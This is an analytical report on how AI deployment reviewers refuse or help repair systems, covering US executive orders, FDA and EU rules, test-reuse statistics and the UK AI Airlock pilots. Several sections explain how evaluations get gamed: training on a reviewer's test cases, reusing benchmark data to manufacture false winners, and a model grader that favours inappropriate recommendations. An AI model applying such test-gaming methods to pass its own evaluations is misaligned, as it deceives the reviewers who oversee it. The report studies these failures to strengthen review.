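# Supportive Remediation and Pass-Fail Gatekeeping in AI Deployment Review

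## What a deployment review can do with a system that falls short

In a deployment review, someone other than the team that built an artificial intelligence (AI) system examines it before it is released or used. The reviewer may be a regulator, a buyer, a hired tester or a separate team inside the developer's company. The applicant is the system's developer or the organisation that plans to use it. Some reviewers practise pass-fail gatekeeping, in which they approve or refuse the system and give no help with repair. Others practise supportive remediation, in which they explain what is wrong, advise on repairs and examine the system again. The question of which practice yields safer systems became more pressing in 2026, when the US government for the first time kept finished AI models from the public.

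In a hypothetical case, a company offers hospitals a tool that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent patients to the front of the radiologist's queue. In the reviewer's tests, the tool catches 94 of 100 collapsed lungs on images from fixed X-ray machines, but only 70 of 100 on images from the portable machines that staff wheel to the beds of the sickest patients. The developer had trained the tool almost entirely on images from fixed machines. The gap is a finding, meaning a specific fault or missing piece of evidence that the reviewer reports.

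The reviewer could simply refuse. That keeps the tool away from patients, but the applicant learns only that it failed and may change the wrong thing before trying again. Giving reasons takes the reviewer little extra work and shows the applicant where to look. The reviewer might also advise the company to collect images from portable machines, retrain the tool and return for another test. If the tool then reads such images properly, the company has made a real fix, one that removes the fault itself. If the company instead gets hold of the reviewer's 100 test images and trains on those, the tool will pass but still miss collapsed lungs on the wards. This is a narrow fix, which gets a system through the test that exposed the fault without removing the fault. The usual guard against it is a fresh retest, which uses cases the applicant has not seen. Without one, good advice can lead to a false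 pass, the approval of a system that has a serious fault.

A reviewer can also approve a faulty system. A waiver permits deployment without meeting a stated requirement. A hospital with too few radiologists might grant one on the ground that a tool with a blind spot is better than leaving images unread until morning. That could be right, but the harm would fall on patients whose images the tool reads poorly. A conditional approval permits deployment while the applicant repairs named faults by a deadline. Here the hospital might use the tool on fixed-machine images at once and give the company six months to repair the rest. Whether this works depends on what the reviewer does when the six months are up. If the applicant has not repaired the faults, the reviewer can escalate from advice to warnings, penalties or refusal.

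### Refusing and helping are separate powers

Whether a reviewer can refuse a system and whether it helps fix the system vary independently, and real reviewers exist with all four combinations. These replies therefore don't fit on one scale from strict to lenient, with refusal at one end and coaching at the other.

| | Gives no help with repair | Helps with repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Can refuse** | EU certifier of medical devices | US Food and Drug Administration |
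| **Cannot refuse** | Bias auditor of a hiring tool in New York City | US standards agency testing a frontier model |

New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and ethnic group. The law sets no passing score, so a poor result does not in itself bar the tool, though other discrimination law still applies. The auditor has no duty to help improve the tool.

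The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has helped AI developers without having the power to block a release. In 2024 it made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day). NIST was to get access to their major new models before and after public release, and planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. The agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for a public account of the tests, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Regulatory sandboxes also put advice first. In these supervised programmes, developers test products with a regulator's advice and sometimes under relaxed rules.

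In the European Union, the maker of any medical device above the lowest risk class needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national government has designated to check products. The notified body can withhold the certificate and reports where the device falls short of the law, but EU law forbids it to sell consultancy to the manufacturers it assesses. The ban is meant to prevent capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the companies it reviews instead of the public.

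The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would review the X-ray tool in the United States, both advises applicants and rejects devices that fall short. Before applying, a developer can ask FDA staff for written feedback on a planned study. If reviewers find a gap in an application of the most common type, they can pause the review and send a letter listing the deficiencies, which the applicant has 180 days to answer. An applicant that cannot correct the deficiencies cannot sell the device. A regulator can therefore help applicants improve while keeping the power to reject them, and that power gives them good reason to take its advice seriously.

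### Who reviews AI systems today

Safety teams inside AI companies usually see a system first and have the fullest access to it, but the executives above them determine whether they can refuse to approve it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models. Staff raised these concerns months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing.

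Buyers can reject a system only for their own use. The Congressional Research Service reports that President Donald Trump, in a June 2026 memorandum, told US national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. If an agency rejects a system, the developer can still sell it elsewhere, though a very large buyer may have wider influence.

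Outside testers, whether paid auditors or non-profit evaluation groups, examine what the developer agrees to show them. They can decline to endorse a system, but they cannot stop its release unless a law or contract makes release depend on their verdict. Product regulators such as the FDA can stop a release within their field, but no comparable US regulator approves general-purpose chatbots.

National AI institutes have technical staff and early access to models but usually no veto. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after deployment. When US officials began to consider a review system, Tom's Hardware compared the plan to the British one and reported that the government would get early access without blocking releases.

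### The US position since June 2026

The immediate cause of the American plan was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities the company announced in April 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 contains the review procedure.

First, security agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the definition.

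A developer may then voluntarily ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, who may include operators of critical infrastructure, so the government's access period can end well before a public launch.

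The order is much less clear about what officials should do with the access. Just Security, a law and policy publication, observes that the order does not expressly state the purpose of the 30 days; press coverage suggested that officials would use them to identify and address vulnerabilities. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its WSGR Data Advisor, notes that officials have to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Officials have no deadline for replying, and a developer has little way to contest a designation. The order does provide for remediation elsewhere, through a clearinghouse that coordinates patches for software vulnerabilities, but this helps the owners of vulnerable software. No clause requires a reviewer to tell an AI developer what to repair in its model.

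The order also gives no one the power to refuse a model. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service saw gaps in the voluntary design's coverage, since major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks.

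Officials finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not, but the White House declined to disclose its contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Press reports revealed some details. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described an exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download, and according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework says it cannot be interpreted to restrict open models after release. By September a coalition from left and right was asking for publication. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework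 is an incumbent advantage*, argued that this benefited the large companies that had read the rules. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that outsiders could not answer from the available information, including which models it covers.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote for the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that this voluntary system amounts to licensing. The argument rests on events surrounding the framework. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch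 in July. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together they let the administration set the standard, influence who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model.

The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group and a severe critic of the administration, so its account of motives deserves some caution. Its point about legal power has support from a less partisan source, the law firm Wilson Sonsini, whose lawyers had noted that the order's disclaimer does not address export controls and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair name for the power the government has exercised, even though that power comes from outside the framework. But it describes the procedure poorly, because an applicant to the FDA can read the rules and receives a list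 of deficiencies, whereas a frontier developer faces a classified threshold and has no assurance of an explanation. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result "almost vibes-based" in a remark to Politico that PYMNTS reprinted.

Congress has not replaced this arrangement with a statute. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. At the end of that month, the White House turned instead to promises from companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company xAI signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called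 it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement.

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On the announced terms, the auditors can report faults but cannot hold back a model.

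### Duties in the EU and the US states

The EU's AI Act goes further towards requiring a pass before sale. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, will have to show that they meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and other matters before they put a system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers carry out this assessment themselves. Outside certifiers are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already required certification. National authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market. None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

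California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but none of them makes release depend on approval. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines published frameworks with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, described the audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

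## How to tell whether a review made systems safer

A review can make the AI systems in use safer in three ways. It can keep faulty systems out, such as when a regulator rejects the X-ray tool. It can improve the systems it examines, such as when the tool's developer makes a real fix. It can also change what developers build before they apply, because a company that expects a test on images from portable machines has reason to collect such images from the start.

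A review's effect on what developers build is hard to see in the reviewer's records, because developers remove faults before anyone can find them. The effect can also be unhelpful. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Most reached the market because the maker showed "substantial equivalence" to a product already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a start-up gains little from a long trial, because investors reward clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices with or without proof of benefit. If they are right, the FDA's standard encourages developers to build products that resemble older ones.

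Some systems never reach the reviewer. New York City lets employers decide whether its law on hiring tools covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months, and Metaxa and co-authors (2025) could find only 116 by early November 2024. Many employers may have used no tool that the law covers, so these counts don't measure evasion. But the city was poorly equipped to detect evasion. According to a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance checks were inaccurate.

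A stricter or slower review can lead more developers to avoid it. A reviewer could improve the safety of every system it sees while the market as a whole gets no safer.

### Approval rates and satisfied applicants

A high approval rate may mean that the applicants were good, that the reviewer helped them improve, that the test was easy, or that everyone kept trying until they passed. *Quality control of B-lines analysis in stress Echo 2020* describes a scheme that certified people to read lung ultrasound images. All 60 candidates qualified, 26 at the first attempt, 24 at the second and 10 at the third. The final pass rate would be 100% whether the late passers had learned to read the images or had been lucky.

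Asking applicants whether the review helped them is no better, because people can find a review useful even when it prompts no more action than usual. In *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned Norwegian municipal home-care services to a visit from labour inspectors, a half-day workshop with inspectors, or neither. Managers and staff representatives rated the usefulness of inspections at 4.06 out of 5 and workshops at 3.89, a difference that could easily be chance. But 97% of managers said they had taken or planned measures to improve working conditions after an inspection, compared with 78% after a workshop and 81% of those the inspectors had left alone.

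Even the inspected managers reported only their own actions and intentions. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) followed the employees' health and sick leave and found no statistically significant effect of either inspections or workshops. About two-thirds of the employees who answered the first survey dropped out of later ones, and the pandemic began midway through, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit. It does show that good ratings and promised repairs can occur without a detectable improvement in outcomes.

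### An illustration with 100 systems

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 systems, 30 have a serious fault and 70 are sound. The reviewer's test catches 80% of the faulty systems and always passes the sound ones. Any result that includes a fraction of a system is an average over many such groups.

| What the reviewer does | Systems deployed | Faulty systems deployed | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
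| Tests once and refuses those that fail | 76 | 6 | 7.9% |
| Allows three attempts with the system unchanged | 84.6 | 14.6 | 17.3% |
| Helps with repair, then repeats the old test | 100 | 10.8 | 10.8% |
| Helps with repair, then gives a fresh retest | 96.2 | 7.0 | 7.2% |

With a single attempt, the test catches 24 of the 30 faulty systems and misses 6. Suppose that refused developers resubmit their systems unchanged up to two more times. A faulty system fails all three tests with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so nearly half of the faulty systems eventually get through. This assumes that the test's errors are independent, as they might be if the reviewer drew a new random sample of cases each time. If the test always caught the same faults, repetition would change nothing. Real tests probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

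Repeated attempts are easier to defend when a test also fails candidates who deserve to pass. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* examined three student tests and estimated that 60–65% of those who failed would pass an equivalent second test. More than half of the students who failed were competent, so a second chance mostly corrected mistakes. The British examiners in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* saw no academic reason to cap attempts at tests they considered reliable, and one doctor qualified after 35 attempts across three examinations. Sound systems never fail in the illustration, so it shows the case where retries are hardest to defend.

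Suppose instead that the reviewer coaches the 24 developers whose systems failed, and that 80% of them make a real fix. That gives 19.2 repaired systems and 4.8 with only a narrow fix. If the reviewer repeats the old test and every narrow fix passes it, all 100 systems reach the market and 10.8 of them are faulty. If a fresh retest catches 80% of the narrow fixes, about one gets through, so 96.2 systems reach the market and 6.96 of them are faulty.

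Compared with a single refusal, help followed by a fresh retest deploys 19 more sound systems and slightly more faulty ones, but a smaller share of the deployed systems are faulty. Single refusal deploys fewer faulty systems partly because the illustration assumes that refused developers do not return. If they resubmit unchanged systems for up to three attempts in total, refusal deploys twice as many faulty systems as coaching.

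The effect of systems skipping the review can outweigh all of this. If 20 more systems skipped it and 30% of them were faulty, they would add 6 faulty systems to the market, as many as the test misses.

### When help lowers the share of faulty systems

The result depends on a few quantities. Let U be the number of faulty applicants, S the number of sound ones and d the share of faults that the first test detects. Let r be the share of coached developers who make a real fix, and m the chance that a narrow fix passes the retest. A single refusal deploys U(1 − d) faulty systems alongside S sound ones. For every system that the reviewer coaches, help adds on average r sound systems and (1 − r)m faulty ones. The overall share of faulty systems falls if the added systems contain fewer faulty ones per sound one than the systems already deployed:

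(1 − r)m / r < U(1 − d) / S

In the illustration, the right-hand side is 6/70, or 0.086. The left-hand side is 0.25 with the old test and 0.05 with the fresh one, so only the fresh retest meets the condition. If 80% of the fixes are real, the retest has to catch about two-thirds of the narrow ones. If the reviewer kept a test that every narrow fix passes, 92% of the fixes would have to be real.

If the retest catches narrow fixes at the same rate as the first test caught the original faults, then m equals 1 − d and the detection rate cancels out. Coaching then lowers the share whenever coached systems are sound more often than the original applicants were, which here means that more than 70% of the fixes must be real. Coaching is therefore easiest to justify where fewer applicants are sound. Where 95 in 100 are already sound, more than 95% of the fixes must be real for coaching to lower the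 share.

Assuming equal detection may be too generous. A developer who patches a system to pass the reviewer's cases without fixing the fault may also stop similar cases from revealing it, which would raise m.

### Share or number

The share of faulty systems matters most when each user relies on one system but could have chosen another. For example, when a hospital buys one X-ray tool, its patients' risk depends on the chance that the tool is faulty. Adding fault-free tools to the market reduces that chance.

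The number of faulty systems matters more when a single one can harm people who never chose it, as when a model would help an attacker break into computer networks. For harm of this kind, 6.96 faulty systems are worse than 6, and the 19 additional sound ones don't make up for the difference, however useful they are in other ways. A reviewer of such models has a stronger case for refusing without a second chance, provided that the refusal holds.

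Neither figure accounts for how many people use a system. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to recall records. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for almost 99% of the recalled units. Approving one faulty product from a large company may do more harm than approving ten from small ones, so a good evaluation would also weight each fault by the number of people exposed to it.

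### Why a reused test loses its value

A fresh retest needs new cases that someone has to collect and label, so a reviewer will be tempted to reuse the old ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly reusing test cases can go wrong even when nobody cheats. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random features and a label that was in effect a coin toss, so no model could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. They used half the records for training and set aside the other half as a holdout, the data on which an analyst checks a model.

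The simulated analyst looked for features that happened to correlate with the labels in the training half and kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout. A model built from the 500 most strongly correlated features then scored over 63% on the holdout. Each check against the holdout had let some of its chance patterns into the model, so testing on the holdout could no longer reveal them.

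In a deployment review, developers learn about the test through verdicts and findings. Dwork and colleagues show how much this can raise the chance of error when the test is reused. If everything the developer has learned from the test fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possibilities for what they learned, so an error that a fresh test would make with probability β has a probability of at most 2^k × β. Three pass-fail verdicts amount to three bits, so a 1% risk of error can grow to at most 8%. A letter describing which images the tool misread contains thousands of bits, which pushes the limit far above 100% and makes it useless. A fresh retest is therefore more necessary after detailed findings.

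Even if a reviewer reveals only whether each change passed, repeated attempts can get harmful changes approved. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who submitted 50 changes to be tested on the same 100 cases and used the pass-fail results to search for changes that suited those cases. No change could improve the model, but a reviewer who made no allowance for repeated attempts approved at least one harmful change in 75% of the simulations. Stricter thresholds that accounted for the number of attempts kept this figure to the intended 10%.

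Allouah and Duchi (2026) compared sparse and detailed feedback in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* They attacked four public tests of language models by trying thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models, then combining the rules that scored well. They counted the combination as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions. This happened in 48.5% of trials when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when the attacker saw scores on separate tasks.

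These deliberate attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a reviewer would allow one applicant. Allouah and Duchi also point out that ordinary reuse of test data has often looked harmless. For example, a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions found little severe overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of particular test data. If a reviewer allows three attempts, the larger danger is probably that the applicant will train directly on the cases in the findings.

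Small leaks of information about a test can add up when many applicants take it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

Dividing the test cases in advance can help a reviewer spot narrow fixes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering in Thai, has a published part for practice, a hidden part that produces the official score and a reserve of 672 questions in case the hidden part leaks. The published and hidden parts are equally hard, so a model that does much better on the published questions has probably trained on them. A reviewer could compare a system's results on published and hidden cases in the same way.

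Dwork and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, a program that controls the developer's access to the test results. If the developer's own results agree with the hidden test results, the program only confirms the match. If they disagree, it gives the hidden result with a little random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements.

A reviewer can also ignore improvements too small to trust. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied updates to prediction models across five datasets. When the same data were used to select and evaluate updates, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were no better, or worse, on new data. Among those with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, the figure was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's procedure evaluated each update on data that had not been used to select it and required a gain clearly above a minimum, which cut false improvements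 to 1.7% or less. Without such controls, a series of individually plausible approvals can slowly make a product worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep".

### A trial that would answer the question

Existing records cannot show whether testing and advice make systems safer, because developers choose how much of each to seek. Lee and colleagues found that AI devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* likewise links missing performance studies to a higher recall risk. Validation may prevent recalls, but careful companies are also more likely to run studies and to build good devices. Randomly assigning developers to different amounts of testing and advice would separate these two explanations.

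In a suitable trial, the reviewer would enrol developers, test their systems and randomly divide the systems that failed into two groups. Developers in both groups would receive the verdict, but only one group would also receive an explanation of the findings and advice on repair. Both groups would face the same pass mark and have the same number of further attempts, each on cases that neither the developers nor their advisers had seen. If a developer had several systems in the trial, all of them should go into the same group, or its staff would share the advice between groups.

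Testers who did not know which developers had received help would then examine every approved system on another fresh set of cases. This examination would need to be more thorough than the retest that decided approval, or almost every deployed system would pass and the groups would look alike. The main result should be the share of all randomised applicants who put a faulty system into use. Comparing only approved systems would mislead, because help changes who gets approved. The researchers should also report how many of each group's deployed systems were sound.

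Suppose 20% of the verdict-only group would deploy a faulty system and help would halve that. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the number of applicants needed in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

That is about 200 applicants in each group, far more than AI assurance pilots have enrolled so far. Smaller differences require much larger trials. In the illustration, single refusal leads to 6 faulty deployments per 100 applicants, and coaching with a fresh retest leads to 7. A trial would need about 10,000 applicants in each group to tell them apart. It would need only about 250 in each group to distinguish coaching from three unchanged attempts, which lead to 14.6 faulty deployments per 100. A trial of realistic size could therefore detect a large benefit or a serious failure,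 but not a small difference.

Incidents after release would show whether the faults that testers find are the ones that hurt people, but they are too rare and slow to appear to be a good main outcome. Lee and colleagues found recalls for 6.3% of devices, and a trial would need about 700 devices in each group to detect a halving of that rate. Only 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a similar analysis of 903 devices, found a median delay of 1.2 years, and a quarter of recalls took 2.9 years or more. Three years of follow-up would be sensible for a hospital tool, but a frontier model may be obsolete by then.

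In the Norwegian trial, the researchers assigned 132 municipalities to groups before inviting them to take part, and only 96 did. They also had to abandon a planned fourth group, which would have used an online risk-assessment tool, and move its municipalities into the others. Dropout weakened the surveys but not the sick-leave records, which came from a national register. An AI trial should therefore enrol developers before assigning them to groups, and collect incidents from users and public records so that the results don't depend on developers continuing to cooperate. The Norwegian inspectors also gave advice during their visits, so the trial could not separate the effect of help from the effect of enforcement.

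A reviewer should withhold an explanation of a dangerous fault only if it can keep the system out of use, so this trial suits a regulator or buyer with the power to refuse. The trial would also miss developers who build differently because they expect a review, and those who avoid one. A government could measure these effects by introducing the same review in different sectors at randomly chosen times. Researchers would then compare the faults in first applications and count the systems on sale that had never been submitted for review.

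## Advising developers before they apply: AI sandboxes and assurance pilots

The company with the X-ray tool could have avoided its fault by asking, before it trained anything, whether the reviewer would want results from portable machines. Finding out then would have taken a few emails, and the company could have collected the right images from the start. Finding out after a failed test means collecting new images, retraining the tool and going through another round of review. Early advice is meant to show developers what evidence a reviewer will want while they can still change the design.

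The established form of this advice is the FDA's pre-submission meeting. The developer sends the agency a description of the device, a draft study plan and specific questions, such as how many hospitals the images should come from. FDA staff aim to answer in writing within 70 days, and the developer can meet with them to discuss the answers. The service is free. Staff don't judge study results at this stage, and following their advice doesn't guarantee clearance. But the FDA says it will generally stand by its advice unless the plans change or important new safety questions emerge.

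This kind of help is unlikely to lead to narrow fixes, because the developer learns which topics the test covers without seeing any of its cases. But FDA staff work from the developer's description of a device that may not exist yet. They might well ask about portable machines, but they can't find a fault that only testing would reveal.

A meeting also works best when the regulator already knows what evidence to ask for. Regulators often don't know this for newer AI products, and the UK and Singapore have both set up programmes partly to find out.

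### The UK's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024. British device law dates from 2002 and was largely written for products that behave the same way every time. Language models don't, so their makers can struggle to work out what the law requires. Through the Airlock, the MHRA selects a few such products, plans tests with their makers and uses the results to identify where the rules need changing.

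About 40 developers applied for the pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), two staff members read each application. They looked for new products that could benefit patients, raised a regulatory problem and were ready for testing. MHRA interviewed nine applicants and chose five, one of which became insolvent and withdrew. The emphasis on readiness made sense in a short programme, but it favoured companies that were already capable, so if their products later prove safer than average, the selection may be the reason.

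Each company had a case manager at the MHRA, and they jointly wrote a test plan. Some tests were workshops where regulators, doctors and engineers discussed how the product might behave. In others, the developer ran the product on stored or synthetic data. A few took place in hospitals, where the product ran alongside normal care but clinicians did not use its output to treat patients.

Taking part did not count as approval. MHRA staff did not review the companies' technical files, some of which did not exist yet, and did not see the datasets behind the tests. They wanted to learn where the rules were unclear, and left decisions about each product's compliance for later.

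Philips used a language model to write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports and had a model grade samples of the writing. Radiologists found that the grader gave higher marks to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones. OncoFlow, whose tool prepares cancer cases for hospital team meetings, found that language models extracted facts from medical reports far better than hand-written rules. Newton's Tree, which makes a dashboard for monitoring other companies' AI tools, reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found signs at one of them that clinicians were relying on the AI too heavily.

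### One product from problem to result

The fourth pilot product, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions about national treatment guidelines. Language models can hallucinate, which means giving a fluent answer that is false. To address this, AutoMedica made the model look up passages from the guidelines and base its answers on them. In a test of this approach, doctors put clinical questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, a general chatbot, without knowing which one they were using. Human evaluators then checked the answers.

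| Version of SmartGuideline | System | Answers checked | Hallucinations | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| First | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Second | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Second | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The first version never hallucinated, but it often failed to answer. Strict safety rules made it sensitive to small changes in wording. It could also draw only on the guidelines, although many questions were about drugs. After AutoMedica added entries from the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference, failures to answer fell from 8.5% to 1.1%.

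This looks like a real fix, because the company added missing knowledge instead of tuning the tool to particular questions. However, MHRA does not report whether the second round used new questions, and reusing the old ones could explain part of the improvement. The second version also still had trouble with wording. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needed a referral, but gave no answer when a doctor asked for the "referral criteria".

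The absence of hallucinations in 436 answers also does not prove that the tool never hallucinates. If the true rate were 0.7%, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in that many answers. At that rate, a tool that answered 1,000 questions a day would hallucinate about seven times a day. The table also leaves out a subtler danger, because an answer that omitted an important warning did not count as a failure to answer.

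The comparison with ChatGPT-4o tests the product's design, but it can't show what MHRA's advice added because there was no control case in which AutoMedica worked without it. One participant in the pilot told evaluators that the work was "something we need to do anyway" and that the programme helped the company focus on it. The Airlock may therefore have sped up some repairs that companies would otherwise have made later.

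### Seven more products in phase 2

Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026. MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications, this time grouping them so that several companies worked on the same regulatory problem. The makers of only three products ran tests on data, while the makers of the other four took part in workshops, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

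| Product | What it does | Main question | Tests on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes from consultations | When does note-taking become diagnosis? | Yes |
| Nu and Aegis | Support people losing weight | When does wellness advice become medical? | No |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises hospital records at discharge | How should the maker control updates? | Yes |
| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor a tool with few patients? | No |
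| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | How can a maker detect worse results on some skin tones? | No |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses bowel cancer slides | Which measures of accuracy are suitable? | Yes |
| Octopath | Looks for cancer on tissue slides | How should experts judge a tool that sees more than they do? | No |

The TORTUS tests show why a regulator might want evidence from ordinary use. The company tested two safeguards. The Shell compares the draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites claims that the transcript doesn't support. The other blocks improper instructions, such as a request to add a diagnosis. Both worked in simulated consultations. In real ones, the Shell still worked, but the second safeguard made no significant difference because clinicians rarely give such instructions. A developer who had tested only against deliberate attacks would have overestimated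 how much that safeguard helped.

According to the company's own figures in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the Shell cut the share of text chunks that strayed beyond note-taking from 2.9% to 1.3% in real consultations. The programme report's figures are for whole notes and are much higher, with such material in about 39% of notes without safeguards and 20% with them. The two sets of figures agree if a typical note has about 17 chunks and the errors occur independently, so a low error rate per chunk can still affect one note in five.

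Clinicians must check each TORTUS note before saving it, but MHRA warns that they may check less carefully as they come to trust the product. TORTUS was already in use in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own devices. MHRA responded to the findings by recommending clearer guidance and did not rule on whether TORTUS belonged in a higher class.

The companies ran all the phase 2 tests and analysed the results themselves, with advice from MHRA on the design. TORTUS deserves credit for reporting that one safeguard had little effect, since it had an interest in a good result. But it had built and deployed both safeguards before it joined the Airlock, so the tests don't show that the Airlock improved the product.

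### What the evaluators measured

MHRA commissioned an outside evaluation of each phase. University of Nottingham researchers observed the pilot's meetings and held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Companies said they had gained a better understanding of the rules and more systematic ways to test safety, as well as publicity and legitimacy. For phase 2, the research agency Woodnewton used interviews, observation and questionnaires. Satisfaction was high, although some participants found the workshops too theoretical, and technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing.

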